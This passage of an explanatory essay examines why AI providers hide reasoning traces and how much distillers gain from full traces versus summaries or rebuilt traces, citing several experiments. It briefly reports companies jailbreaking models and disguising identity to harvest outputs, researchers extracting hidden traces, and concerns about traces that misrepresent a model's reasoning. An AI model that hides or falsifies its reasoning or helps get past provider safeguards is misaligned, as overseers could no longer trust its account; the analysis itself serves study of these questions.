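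Developers can still block a harmful action without seeing the reasoning, because their own software runs the model's tool calls and can refuse a command to delete a database, for example. With the trace, they could see the problem earlier and learn the reason for it. The changes that prompted O'Shei's post also closed leaks in OpenAI's defenses rather than withdrawing anything OpenAI had meant customers to have.

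A provider could separate reasoning traces from what users normally see and still let developers open them. The developer Armin Ronacher, who regrets that companies hide the traces, wrote in August 2026 that those of open-weight models can be long and confusing, and that this is probably a good reason to separate them.

Anthropic made much of this case itself when it showed the raw thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The first benefit it listed was trust, because people who could observe how Claude thinks would find its answers easier to understand and check. It added that this might help users get better outputs. When it switched to summaries three months later, it didn't say that the benefit had turned out to be small.

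The developers are right only if the trace contains information that they would act on and that the summary leaves out. The trace also has to reflect, at least roughly, how the model reached its answer, because a developer who trusts a plausible but misleading trace may fix the wrong thing.

### Hiding that may not stop copying

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech write that providers assume summaries keep the practical benefits of a reasoning model while preventing others from stealing its abilities. In their experiments, however, student models learned to reason from traces that another model had rebuilt from answers and summaries. Javaheri and colleagues report that data anyone can easily get from current APIs improved student models' reasoning as much as full hidden traces did.

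A summary can leave out what a developer needs and still give a copier enough, because the two need different things. Training a student model requires a trace that leads sensibly to the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues don't require the rebuilt trace to match the real one. A developer investigating a wrong answer needs the steps the model really took. A trace rebuilt from the answer 47 would probably be a tidy justification of 47. Hiding the trace could therefore hurt honest users a good deal while hindering a distiller very little, which is the strongest objection to hiding it.

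These results don't establish that companies should show their traces. A provider that believed them could send even less, by dropping the summaries or shortening the answers. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defense probably fails if it leaks enough information to reconstruct approximate traces. They then discuss defenses that work on batches of data, which they think could be more effective, and they don't propose showing the traces. Zhang and colleagues also note that traces can contain private information, which is a reason to hide them whether or not that stops copying.

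The argument holds only if rebuilt traces are nearly as good as real ones for the skills that distillers want most, including long software jobs. But Zhang and colleagues tested small student models on mathematics, science and coding problems. If rebuilding takes extra time and money, or loses some quality at the frontier, hiding the trace still slows a distiller down, and the companies could reasonably say this is all they need.

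### Distillation as ordinary practice

Mark Zuckerberg defended distillation on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that all AI models derive from human knowledge and that open-source AI depends on models learning from other models. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He worried that American developers already face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that the United States could not lead in open models if it restricted distillation too. He was not against slowing Chinese companies down, since he still supported export controls on chips.

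The essay also contains a reply to the safeguards argument, although Zuckerberg didn't present it as one. He expects that spreading strong cybersecurity skills widely will make systems safer, just as open-source software has become more secure because more people find and fix its flaws. His example was Hugging Face, which hosts open models and used such models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. If he is right, a distilled model without its teacher's refusals is less of a threat than OpenAI and Anthropic fear. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, before a fix has reached every machine that runs the software. He was more cautious about biology, calling for humility because there are few precedents. He preferred to control physical materials and said that the strategy should change if harmful cases began to appear.

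Zuckerberg's principle is about what people can observe, and customers can't observe a trace that the provider never sends. Someone could accept the principle and conclude that companies may hide their models' reasoning while rivals may train on everything else. It is an argument against punishing distillers, but it doesn't oblige companies to help them.

Zuckerberg also has an interest in the outcome. Meta planned to start releasing some open models again, and a developer trying to catch up benefits from being free to learn from the leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that critics found the essay self-serving. One of them, Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, which campaigns on digital rights, considered Zuckerberg out of touch even at the best of times but agreed with him about the importance of open-source AI.

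Nathan Lambert has less at stake commercially and gives more detail. He worked on Olmo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026), he describes distillation as an industry standard. Ai2 distilled Olmo from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia relied on Chinese open-weight models for much of the training of its Nemotron models. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered, "Partly." The terms of use for Claude and GPT generally forbid customers from using the output to build competing models, but Lambert says the companies have mostly not enforced them.

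Lambert also shows that it is hard to decide what counts as distillation. A developer might use a GPT model to write examples for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text, use the tool to process a huge number of documents, and then train a new model on the result. Lambert asks whether this final model is distilled from GPT and leaves the question open.

He objects to the phrase "distillation attacks". He thinks the Chinese companies did wrong by jailbreaking models and disguising who they were, and that people should call this abuse. He worries that Congress and the White House will treat distillation itself as the offense and make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models. American academics and small companies rely on these models, and he thinks replacing them would take more than six months. He expects the Chinese companies would probably carry on anyway.

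But Lambert disagrees with Willison about the trace. He writes that "of course" nobody should be able to get information that a developer didn't intend to reveal, such as reasoning traces. He wants American companies to be able to sell access to their models without leaking their intellectual property. He also passes on a suggestion from Kevin Xu, an investor and writer, that distillation may help the leading companies in the long run, because rivals who depend on it won't learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. This suggestion is speculative and would be hard to test.

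The defense of distillation depends on two claims, that the harm comes from fraud and missing safeguards, and that the technique does more good than harm when people use it openly. It doesn't depend on traces being faithful or useful to read, so even if Lambert's whole argument is right, developers could still hide every trace.

### Outside scrutiny

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, argues for showing traces to outsiders who check the models. Outsiders can't inspect the inner workings of a closed model because the tools for that need the model's weights, but they could read its trace instead. Lawyers, doctors and programmers already rely on these models, and the post argues that someone other than the developer should be able to examine how a model reached a particular conclusion.

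The post proposes graduated access rather than asking every company to publish everything, as DeepSeek did with R1. Businesses that use a model for critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get a decision process they could audit. The post praised Anthropic as the most transparent large provider for showing its models' full reasoning, which Anthropic no longer does.

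This proposal fits quite well with the companies' arguments. A regulator checking one disputed decision doesn't need traces in bulk, as a rival would. Giving a few professionals access also wouldn't produce the public complaints that might push a company to train its models to write nicer-looking traces. OpenAI accepted something similar when it worked with Apollo Research, but OpenAI chose Apollo, while Asimov's Addendum says that competitive pressure shouldn't decide how much companies disclose.

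The post admits that the evidence is mixed on whether traces reflect what the model is doing, and a skeptic could say there is no point in auditing them until that is shown. The post argues that researchers need more traces to find out, and to check whether the summaries represent the traces accurately, which outsiders had no tools to do. So the argument holds even if there is considerable doubt about the traces. It would fail if they turned out to be useless as evidence, or if checks by the companies and a few chosen partners already found everything that outsiders would find.

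### The providers' replies

OpenAI first replied that the answer should repeat the useful ideas from the trace, which it admitted was only a partial remedy. That reply is harder to rely on now that OpenAI stresses what the answer leaves out. The two positions are compatible if the missing material, such as false starts and checks, is useful to a student model but not to a person. That may well be true for someone who only wants the result, but a developer looking for a mistake wants to see the false starts.

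Anthropic's reply, in its 2025 documentation, is that summaries give "the full intelligence benefits of extended thinking". This is true in the narrow sense that the model reasons in full before it answers, so the answer is just as good whether the customer reads the trace, a summary or nothing. But that doesn't show that a summary is adequate to read, and Willison wasn't complaining about the quality of the answers. The best argument for summaries is Ronacher's point that raw traces are long and confusing, though it applies more to people who just want to follow along than to people who are debugging.

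The companies reply to defenders of distillation that they don't object to the technique itself. Anthropic called it "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same February 2026 post in which it accused three Chinese companies of abusing it. OpenAI lets its customers use it. Everyone in the debate therefore accepts some distillation, but they disagree about who gets to permit it.

Anthropic's definition of an attack covers only covert, industrial-scale campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) uses a wider definition, which covers the "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another model and doesn't mention concealment. A university group that openly trained a model on GPT's answers against OpenAI's terms could fall under it. OpenAI may have no intention of pursuing such a group,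 but that doesn't resolve Lambert's worry about what lawmakers will do with the companies' vocabulary.

The reply also doesn't help anyone who wants to see the reasoning, since the trace stays hidden from them either way.

### The questions that divide the two sides

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a company owes to its customers or whether a government should protect its country's lead. Much of it depends on facts:

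1. How much more does a student learn from the full trace than from the visible output? If the difference is small, the companies' arguments about distillation give little reason to hide the trace. If it is large, people who want traces shown have to accept faster copying.
2. Can a distiller rebuild a useful trace from answers and summaries? If so, hiding the original protects much less than the first answer would suggest.
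3. Does hidden reasoning stay hidden? In August 2026 researchers reported that they had recovered hidden traces from leading models, and the companies then changed their systems to prevent it, according to The Indian Express. Hiding can only work for as long as such repairs hold.
4. What do users lose when they get a summary or an empty field? The developers' case needs the loss to show up in practice, in mistakes they can't find or agents they stop too late.
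5. What does safety research lose, and does it gain anything? OpenAI's monitoring argument implies that hiding traces from the public keeps them honest enough to study, while the advocates of outside scrutiny fear that nobody independent will get to study them.

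## How much more a student learns from the full reasoning

In January 2025, a thousand reasoning traces were enough to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 hard questions to a Gemini model that still displayed its full reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the traces and answers. The student beat o1-preview on competition mathematics.

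*s1* showed that a student can learn a lot from reasoning traces. Google replaced Gemini's visible thoughts with summaries four months later, but nobody had trained a second student on summaries of the same traces, so it was unclear how much of the gain a distiller would lose. Measuring that loss requires training two copies of one student on the same questions and varying only how much of the teacher's reasoning each copy sees. Anthropic and OpenAI both published comparisons of this kind in the fall of 2026. Outside researchers can't repeat them because they don't have the hidden traces, but they have run similar tests on open-weight models.

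### Anthropic's comparison

In October 2026 Anthropic reported training a pretrained Claude model on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. The student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified when its training text included Opus's full reasoning, and 71.8% when it included summarized reasoning instead.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Human reviewers checked that each problem was solvable and had fair tests. The model gets the problem report and the project's code from before the repair. It has to find and fix the fault, and it passes only if the edited code then passes the project's own tests, which the model doesn't see.

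On 500 problems, those scores mean that the student trained on full reasoning made 402 repairs and the student trained on summaries made 359. The student trained on summaries therefore failed on 141 problems, 44% more than the other student's 98. If the problems are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the gap of 8.6 points is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of test problems. Only repeated training runs would show whether luck in training contributed to it.

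Reasoning would help with this kind of work because it shows the student how to rule out wrong explanations. Suppose a program prints dates one day too early. The teacher might suspect a time-zone error, find that the program never converts time zones, and then notice that a loop starts counting at zero. A student that sees only the tool calls learns that the teacher opened two files and changed one line. A summary might add that the teacher "traced the problem to the loop". Only the trace includes the reason for dropping the time-zone idea, and the student will need to do the same kind of checking on other bugs.

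Anthropic did not give the student's score before the training, so the gap can't be turned into a share of what the student learned. If F is the score with full reasoning, S the score with summaries and B the score before training, the share of the gain that summaries provide is

share = (S − B) / (F − B)

If the student started at 10%, summaries gave it 61.8 of the 70.4 points it would gain from full traces, or 88%. If it started at 65%, they gave it 6.8 of 15.4 points, or 44%. Hiding the traces looks fairly pointless in the first case and quite effective in the second, though the gap between summaries and full traces is 8.6 points in both.

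The low starting score is probably more accurate. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, divides training into pretraining, which teaches language and general knowledge, mid-training on particular subjects, and post-training, which brings out behavior such as following instructions. A model that has only been pretrained would have trouble operating a code editor, let alone using it to fix a program. Most of what Anthropic's student gained may therefore have been ordinary competence at the task, which a model can learn well enough from the visible output.

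But a distiller usually starts with a better student than that. *Arctic-SWE*, an experiment by the research group at the data company Snowflake, began with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that already solved 47.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Using that figure as B in the formula gives a share of 74%. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's student was a different model, and a student that started at 47.4% might have finished with a different score.

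### Shortening the traces

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested how shortening a teacher's traces affects its student. They used two open-weight teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and kept only traces that led to the right answer, about 283,000 from Qwen and 282,000 from gpt-oss. Two other models then rewrote every trace, with instructions to shorten it while preserving the essential logical steps, the key insights and the final answer. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B cut the Qwen traces to about 14% of their original length, and the smaller Ministral-3-14B cut them to about 9%.

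The researchers trained four students on the full traces and on each set of rewrites, and also trained most of them on the answers alone. The table shows the share of test questions that three students answered correctly with Qwen as the teacher. The researchers trained these three with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and trains a small set of added parameters without changing the model's own.

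| Training text | Length compared with the full trace | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 100% | 52.8% | 65.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama's rewrites | 14% | 50.6% | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| Ministral's rewrites | 9% | 50.0% | 62.1% | 81.5% |
| Answers alone | none | 39.0% | 59.0% | 78.1% |

Students trained on full traces scored highest in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Those trained on the rewrites scored 2.2 to 8.5 points lower, a modest loss given that the rewrites were about 90% shorter. Llama's rewrites gave the 0.8B student 84% of the improvement that full traces gave over training on answers alone. The figure was 60% for the Qwen 9B student and 45% for the Llama 8B student.

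The answers-only students also show that training loss is a bad measure of what a student has learned. A Qwen 9B student trained on answers alone finished with a lower loss than one trained on full traces (0.289 compared with 0.314) but scored far worse. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters, the answers-only Qwen 9B student fell to 55.0% and kept writing until it hit the length limit on nearly every question.

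Length wasn't the only thing that mattered, since some students learned more from a summary that kept the logic than from an equally long piece of the original trace. Griot and colleagues cut off each full Qwen trace after as many tokens as Ministral's rewrite of it contained. Llama 8B students and the smallest Qwen student under LoRA learned less from these truncated traces than from the rewrites. The larger students did about as well with them as with Ministral's rewrites, but no better than with Llama's slightly longer ones.

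The way a provider writes its summaries partly determines how much more a student learns from the full reasoning. The sample summary in Anthropic's documentation, which includes every division, would teach a student more than the GPT-5.4 mini summary that lists its steps without carrying them out. The rewriting models in *Compress-Distill* had instructions to keep what matters. A provider worried about distillers is unlikely to give its summarizer the same instructions, so real summaries may teach less than these rewrites did.

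But nearly all the questions in the study were multiple choice, whereas customers of a commercial model get explained answers and often a long record of tool use. A student can learn much more from these than from multiple-choice answers, even without the reasoning.

The teacher's style made a difference too. In all seven set-ups, students lost more from the Llama rewrites of gpt-oss traces than from those of Qwen traces, although the rewriters kept a larger share of the gpt-oss traces, 15 to 21%. The gpt-oss traces were roughly half as long as Qwen's, so perhaps they had less padding and shortening them removed real steps. It's also possible that the long Qwen traces had some drawback that held down the scores of students trained on them.

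The gap also varied by subject. For the three larger students, with Qwen as the teacher and full fine-tuning, full traces led by 4.7 to 8.5 points in medicine but only 1.4 to 4.0 in science. Griot and colleagues attribute this to medical traces being dense with facts such as drug names and dosages, so every cut removes something. A gap measured on Python repairs may therefore be different on security or biology.

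### OpenAI's comparison

In November 2026, OpenAI studied the narrower question of whether harmless work can teach a student skills useful in a cyberattack. The teacher did programming and defensive security tasks, according to OKdiario. One student trained on the visible output, and another had access to the exact traces. OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student, so differences between the finished models should come from the training text.

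This comparison is closer to the choice a real distiller faces than a test with bare answers is. For security work, the tool interactions alone contain the commands the model ran and their results, which make up much of the job. Students trained on the exact traces through supervised fine-tuning still generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks.

OpenAI then put the students through some reinforcement learning, and here the accounts differ:

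- O’Shei wrote that students with exact traces outperformed the others after fine-tuning and "lightweight" reinforcement learning, without any condition.
- Asianet Newsable, carrying a report from the Indian news agency ANI, said that after reinforcement learning the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets".
- OKdiario gave the most detail. Exact traces stayed ahead only when the student could use the most computing that OpenAI tested, and with less computing the student with summaries won.

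The Spanish and Indian reports are compatible if both refer to the computing a student uses to answer a question. For a reasoning model, this inference budget mostly determines how long a trace it may write. O'Shei probably left out this condition when shortening the finding. The most plausible reading is that reinforcement learning eliminated the advantage of exact traces at ordinary budgets but not at the highest ones. That reinforcement learning was "lightweight", and a well-funded rival would do far more, which might change the result in either direction.

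*Compress-Distill* suggests why the budget would matter so much. Students learn the length of their teacher's reasoning as well as its content. Griot and colleagues allowed every student 8,192 tokens per question, and the Llama 8B students trained on full Qwen traces hit that limit on 6 to 15% of questions, mostly ones that needed long calculations. Those trained on the rewrites hit it on 1% or fewer. In mathematics, the usual ranking reversed for the Llama students. Under full fine-tuning, the student trained on full traces scored 67.1%, while the two trained on rewrites scored 70.2% and 68.1%. Under LoRA, the student trained on full traces scored more than eight points below both students trained on rewrites.

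A student that has learned to reason at length needs enough tokens to finish. This may also have been true of OpenAI's students, with those trained on summaries reaching an answer sooner and those trained on full traces pulling ahead once they had enough tokens. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern OKdiario describes.

If so, the value of hidden traces depends on who would use the copy. A company that wants a cheap chatbot will run it on small computing budgets, and would lose little by training on summaries. Someone attacking a well-defended network may be willing to use a lot of computing on one problem, so the result at the largest budget is the relevant one for them. OpenAI's safeguards argument is about this second kind of user, so the advantage of training on full traces still matters to that argument, even though it disappears at ordinary budgets.

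### What reinforcement learning changes

There are good reasons to expect reinforcement learning to narrow the gap. Lu compares fine-tuning to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come from positions that a novice rarely reaches. Similarly, a student that imitates a strong teacher can make an early mistake that the teacher never makes. The training text doesn't cover what to do after that mistake, and each further step takes the student farther from what the text covers.

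Full traces partly protect against this because they include the teacher's errors and recoveries. In the counting problem, for example, the summary left out the correction from 47 to 41. Reinforcement learning gives the student practice with its own mistakes, which may make up for much of what a summary lacks.

It is a slow way to learn, though. Lu points out that the reward reflects only whether the whole attempt succeeded. A student that answers 47 learns that the attempt was bad, but not that the mistake was in the subtraction. It may have to try many variations before it can identify the useful one, while a trace shows it directly.

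Lu's article proposes having the teacher grade every token of the student's own attempts. This would be hard to do with a closed model, because the grading uses the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text.

With enough reinforcement learning, a developer can train a model to reason without a teacher's traces. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 to reason with no earlier exposure to reasoning traces, in runs that lasted thousands of steps. Few distillers could match Microsoft's computing power, so traces are still a shortcut for them. Hiding traces can therefore delay a well-funded rival and make its progress more expensive, but it doesn't permanently limit what the rival's model can do.

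Snowflake's results give a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning can narrow a gap between students. Its two students, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, started at 47.4% and 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified and reached 65.0% and 65.7% after the full training program. The gap shrank from 8.8 points, almost the same size as Anthropic's, to 0.7. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, it shrank from 6.9 points to 1.3. The comparison is only suggestive because these students differed in size, not in what they had copied. A limit shared by both models could also produce the same convergence.

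The experiment also showed how easily this training fails. Two publicly available recipes got the 4B model to about 70% reward on a small set of practice tasks, but neither could keep it there. Snowflake also found that nearly a third of the training tasks in public data sets accept a wrong repair, so the student gets rewarded for bad work. A distiller who relies on reinforcement learning to make up for missing traces has to solve these problems first.

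Whether the gap closes may depend on how researchers measure it. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* finds that reinforcement learning is better at raising a model's success on a single attempt, while distillation is a more efficient way to extend the set of problems the model can solve given several attempts.

Suppose one student always solves the same 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the rest. Another has a 50% chance of solving each of 90 problems and no chance on the other ten. On one attempt, the steady student scores 60 and the erratic one about 45. With eight attempts at each problem, the steady student still solves 60, while the erratic one solves nearly 90 at least once. More reinforcement learning would also help the erratic student more, because a model earns rewards only on problems it sometimes gets right.

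The paper explains this through the mathematics of the two methods. Let p(y) be the probability that the teacher writes a particular text y in reply to a question, and q(y) the probability that the student does. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text reduces a quantity called the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all the texts the teacher might write. If the teacher uses an unusual method with probability 0.1 and the student uses it with probability 0.001, that method alone adds 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46, to the total. Training therefore pushes the student to cover every method the teacher uses, even the rare ones, which the paper calls "mode-covering". Reinforcement learning instead increases the average reward of the student's own attempts, and the student can get a high reward by settling on one method that works. This is "mode-seeking",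 and it leaves the student little reason to retain a rare method that a later problem might need.

If this argument is right, two students could score the same on single attempts after reinforcement learning even though one has a higher ceiling. The paper concludes that evaluations of defenses against distillation should test the student at that ceiling. OpenAI's reported finding that exact traces were ahead only at the largest budget would fit this argument, although a larger budget isn't the same as more attempts. But the paper compares distillation with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that full traces raise the ceiling more than summaries do. Summaries also record which method the teacher used, and a student might learn the rare methods from them just as well.

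OpenAI still found an advantage to full traces in some cases, whereas Javaheri and colleagues found them no better than data from current APIs. The two studies used different students, subjects and budgets, so their results may not contradict each other.

### Stronger students and more data

A stronger student might need the trace less, because it can fill in the missing steps, or it might learn more from it, because it can follow a long argument. *Compress-Distill* has some evidence for both. With Qwen as the teacher and LoRA training, rewriting the traces lowered the smallest student's score by only 2.2 to 2.8 points, and the Qwen 9B student's by 3.2 to 4.7. Griot and colleagues think that a very small model can't imitate long deliberation well, so it loses less when the deliberation is removed.

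But with gpt-oss as the teacher, the smallest student lost about six points, the Qwen 9B student, which had the highest scores, lost four or five, and the 20-billion-parameter student lost about seven. The gap doesn't grow or shrink steadily with the student's size or score. These students also have only 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about a leading Chinese company's model, which is fifty times as large as the largest of them.

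The effect of the amount of data is even less clear. In *s1*, a student trained on the full pool of 59,000 questions did about as well as one trained on only the 1,000 selected from it. Careful choice of examples evidently matters a lot at that scale. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to get its large gain on a small model, and Hindustan Times reports that matching the best models takes far more. It cites Anthropic's count from September 2026, in which five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. That is an average of about 36 million per company, or 45 times DeepSeek's 800,000.

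The value of hiding the trace depends on whether a distiller with summaries can catch up by collecting more of them. *Compress-Distill* doesn't test this, since every student trained on the same questions. But its students with rewritten traces trained on 12 to 30% as many tokens and finished two to nearly eight times as fast, so a distiller could train on several times as many examples with the same amount of computing.

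Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens, so a summary costs a distiller as much as the full trace would. If students needed three times as many summaries to do as well, the distiller would pay three times as much and send three times the traffic through accounts that the provider is trying to find and ban. Hiding the trace would then help the provider even if students could learn just as much from enough summaries. A distiller can also try to rebuild a trace from the summary and the answer, which would take more computing but no extra requests.

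### Who measured the gap

Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in finding a large gap between full reasoning and summaries, because it justifies withholding the traces from paying customers and supports their request that governments treat the copying of reasoning as a security problem. According to The Tribune, Anthropic directs its technical defenses mainly at protecting Claude's reasoning transcripts, so a result showing that a student learns just as much from summaries would have been awkward for the company. A company can also influence the size of the gap without dishonesty, through its choice of student, benchmark, budget and summary style. In *Compress-Distill*, changing the student or the subject changed the gap by several points.

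Griot and colleagues had, if anything, the opposite interest. They were looking for a cheaper way to distill, so their result would have been more attractive if short traces had worked as well as long ones. Full traces still worked better, which makes it more believable that the companies found a real gap, though it is weak evidence of the gap's exact size. OpenAI's study is also more credible if OKdiario's account is right, because a company interested only in defending hidden reasoning would have had no reason to report the budgets at which summaries worked better.

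## Rebuilding the reasoning from answers and summaries

A distiller who can't read a hidden trace can have another model write a replacement. The replacement has to lead from the question to the closed model's answer, and a summary, if the provider sends one, gives some of the steps between. In several experiments, student models have learned from traces made this way, but it is much less clear how much of what they learned came from the closed model.

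### How trace inversion works

Zhang and colleagues call their method trace inversion. Four models take part:

- The teacher is a closed model, here GPT-5.4 mini, which returns only answers and summaries.
- The surrogate is an open reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone can read.
- The inversion model learns from the surrogate how to write a trace that fits a given answer.
- The student trains on the inversion model's traces.

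The researchers collect the surrogate's traces and answers for a set of questions, and another model shortens each trace to imitate the teacher's summaries. They then use ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the inversion model to write the surrogate's full trace from the question, summary and answer. Next, they put questions to GPT-5.4 mini and pass its answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a trace for each question. The student learns from these traces and the teacher's answers.

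For the counting problem, the inversion model would receive the question, the answer of 41 and the 50-token summary. It would probably write several hundred tokens of arithmetic, including both subtractions of 6. It might also include a false start at 47, because the surrogate's traces contain many false starts, but its inputs don't show whether the teacher made that mistake.

Training the model that rebuilds the reasoning made its traces longer and more like the real ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the "closed" model so that they could compare the rebuilt traces with real ones. An ordinary Qwen model, asked to expand R1's answers and summaries, wrote about 980 tokens per question. After training on traces from R1-Distill, a smaller model that DeepSeek had taught with R1's output, it wrote about 4,970. Its word overlap with R1's real traces rose from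 35 to 53 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### What the student gained

The tests were MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), JEEBench (science and mathematics questions from India's engineering entrance exam) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table shows the percentage of problems a small Qwen student model got right after different kinds of training, with R1-Distill as the weak surrogate and R1 as the strong one.

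| Training text | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| Traces rebuilt with the strong surrogate | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| The strong surrogate's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

The paper's main comparison is between training a student on rebuilt traces and training it on the teacher's answers and summaries. On MATH500, the student scored 76.0% with rebuilt traces and 19.8% with answers and summaries, a difference of 56 points. But it had scored 71.2% before any of this training, so the rebuilt traces raised its score by only about 5 points, while answers and summaries lowered it by 51. The untrained score is the fairer baseline because a distiller would discard a student that training had made so much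 worse.

Measured from that baseline, the strong surrogate raised scores by 4.8 points on MATH500 and 15.4 on JEEBench, and made no difference on LiveCodeBench. The weak surrogate raised scores by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, and lowered them by 3.3 on LiveCodeBench. With 500 problems, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 2.8 points if the errors are independent, so the weak surrogate's gain on MATH500 could easily be luck, while the strong surrogate's gain on JEEBench is unlikely to be.

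Zhang and colleagues think the student trained on answers and summaries collapsed because short targets distort the reasoning of a model whose developers have already tuned it well. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries may make this worse. Some only list steps, and a student that imitates them will announce a calculation and then state a result it hasn't worked out. In the earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-5 mini as the teacher, the same kind of training lowered the student's MATH500 score only from 71.2% to 56.8%. The size of the collapse therefore depends on the teacher's text, which makes it a poor measure of what inversion adds.

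### What came from the closed model

The last row of the table matters most for the debate about hiding, because those students never saw any output from GPT-5.4 mini. They trained on traces that R1 wrote by itself and did about as well as the students with rebuilt traces: 3.8 points worse on MATH500, level on JEEBench and 4.3 points better on LiveCodeBench. Anyone can download R1, so nearly all of the gain was available without GPT-5.4 mini.

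Probability theory gives a reason to expect this. A perfect inversion model would write traces in proportion to

P(trace | question, answer) = P(trace | question) × P(answer | trace) / P(answer | question)

where every probability is the surrogate's own. The term P(trace | question) covers the traces the surrogate would write with no help. If it nearly always reaches the teacher's answer anyway, P(answer | question) is close to 1, and so is P(answer | trace) for nearly every trace it writes. The rebuilt traces are then much the same as the surrogate's ordinary ones. The teacher's answer only screens out attempts that would have ended somewhere else. A long written answer or a summary narrows the choice further, because it also indicates the method.

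R1 was a strong surrogate in this sense. By the earlier version's figures, it solved 91.6% of MATH500 and 87.1% of JEEBench, compared with 92.0% and 82.4% for GPT-5 mini. On LiveCodeBench, R1 solved 74.9% and GPT-5 mini 28.2%. The researchers accept that in this situation the surrogate's own traces can be as good as rebuilt ones or better. Their Llama student scored 12 points higher on MATH500 and 8 points higher on JEEBench when trained on R1's own traces than when trained on rebuilt ones.

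The closed model contributed more when the surrogate was weak, as with R1-Distill, which solved only a third of the JEEBench problems. A Qwen student trained on R1-Distill's traces alone scored 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench, worse than with no training. When the same surrogate rebuilt the traces from GPT-5 mini's output, the student scored 73.2% and 31.6%.

Some of that contribution may have been just the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that inversion works however the distiller got the answers and summaries, as long as they are correct. A weak surrogate's own traces often reach a wrong answer. Supplying the correct one prevents that, but the distiller could also get correct answers from a collection of exam problems with an answer key.

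The summaries also improved the student's scores. In the test with R1 as the closed model and R1-Distill as the surrogate, the Qwen student scored 71.8%, 36.3% and 30.9% on the three tests when the inversion model had summaries. Without them it scored 66.4%, 29.7% and 26.2%, which is below the untrained student on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench. Sending no summaries would have protected a provider fairly well against this particular distiller, but it would have left customers with even less to read.

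R1's actual traces were available, so the same experiment can compare them with the rebuilt ones. Students trained on the actual traces scored 79.8%, 44.8% and 33.2%. Measured from the untrained student, the rebuilt traces produced 7% of the actual traces' gain on MATH500 and just under half on the other two tests. Zhang and colleagues write that inversion recovers most of the gap, but they measure from students that training on answers had already harmed. Against the untrained student, which is a fairer baseline, hiding the trace still denied at least half of the gain to a distiller with a weak surrogate.

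More queries improved the student's scores on MATH500 and JEEBench, but LiveCodeBench scores fell slightly. In the GPT-5 mini experiments with the strong surrogate, the Qwen student scored 67.0% on MATH500 after 5,000 queries, still below its starting score. It reached 77.6% with 10,000 queries and 80.8% with 15,000. Over the same range, its JEEBench score rose from 38.8% to 47.3%. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $70.13, so cost would not have been much of a barrier. But more queries also mean more training text, and a student given more of R1's own traces might have improved as well.

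These students were small and could learn a lot from R1. When a company trains a model near the frontier, its student already knows most of what open traces can teach, and the company wants the skills that only the closed model has. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to help more when the teacher is much stronger than the best surrogate. The argument from probability partly supports them, since the teacher's answers then contain information that the surrogate lacks. But the inversion model still has to fill in the steps, and it learned to write steps from a model that can't solve the problem. On a hard enough problem, it may write a fluent trace that reaches the right answer but is missing steps in the middle. Experiments with small students and a surrogate about as strong as the teacher can't show which effect is larger.

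### The danger of knowing the answer

A model that already has the answer may justify it instead of working it out. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how training on such reasoning affects a student model. They had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, write two sets of traces for 935 mathematics problems. For one set, the model saw only the problem. For the other, it also saw the correct answer and was asked to write reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

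The copy trained on unaided traces scored 95.1% on MATH500, almost exactly the model's earlier score, while the copy trained on traces written toward the answer scored 78.9%. On problems from the AIME, a harder American competition, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%. Both sets of traces were correct, so a distiller who checks only final answers would not notice anything wrong.

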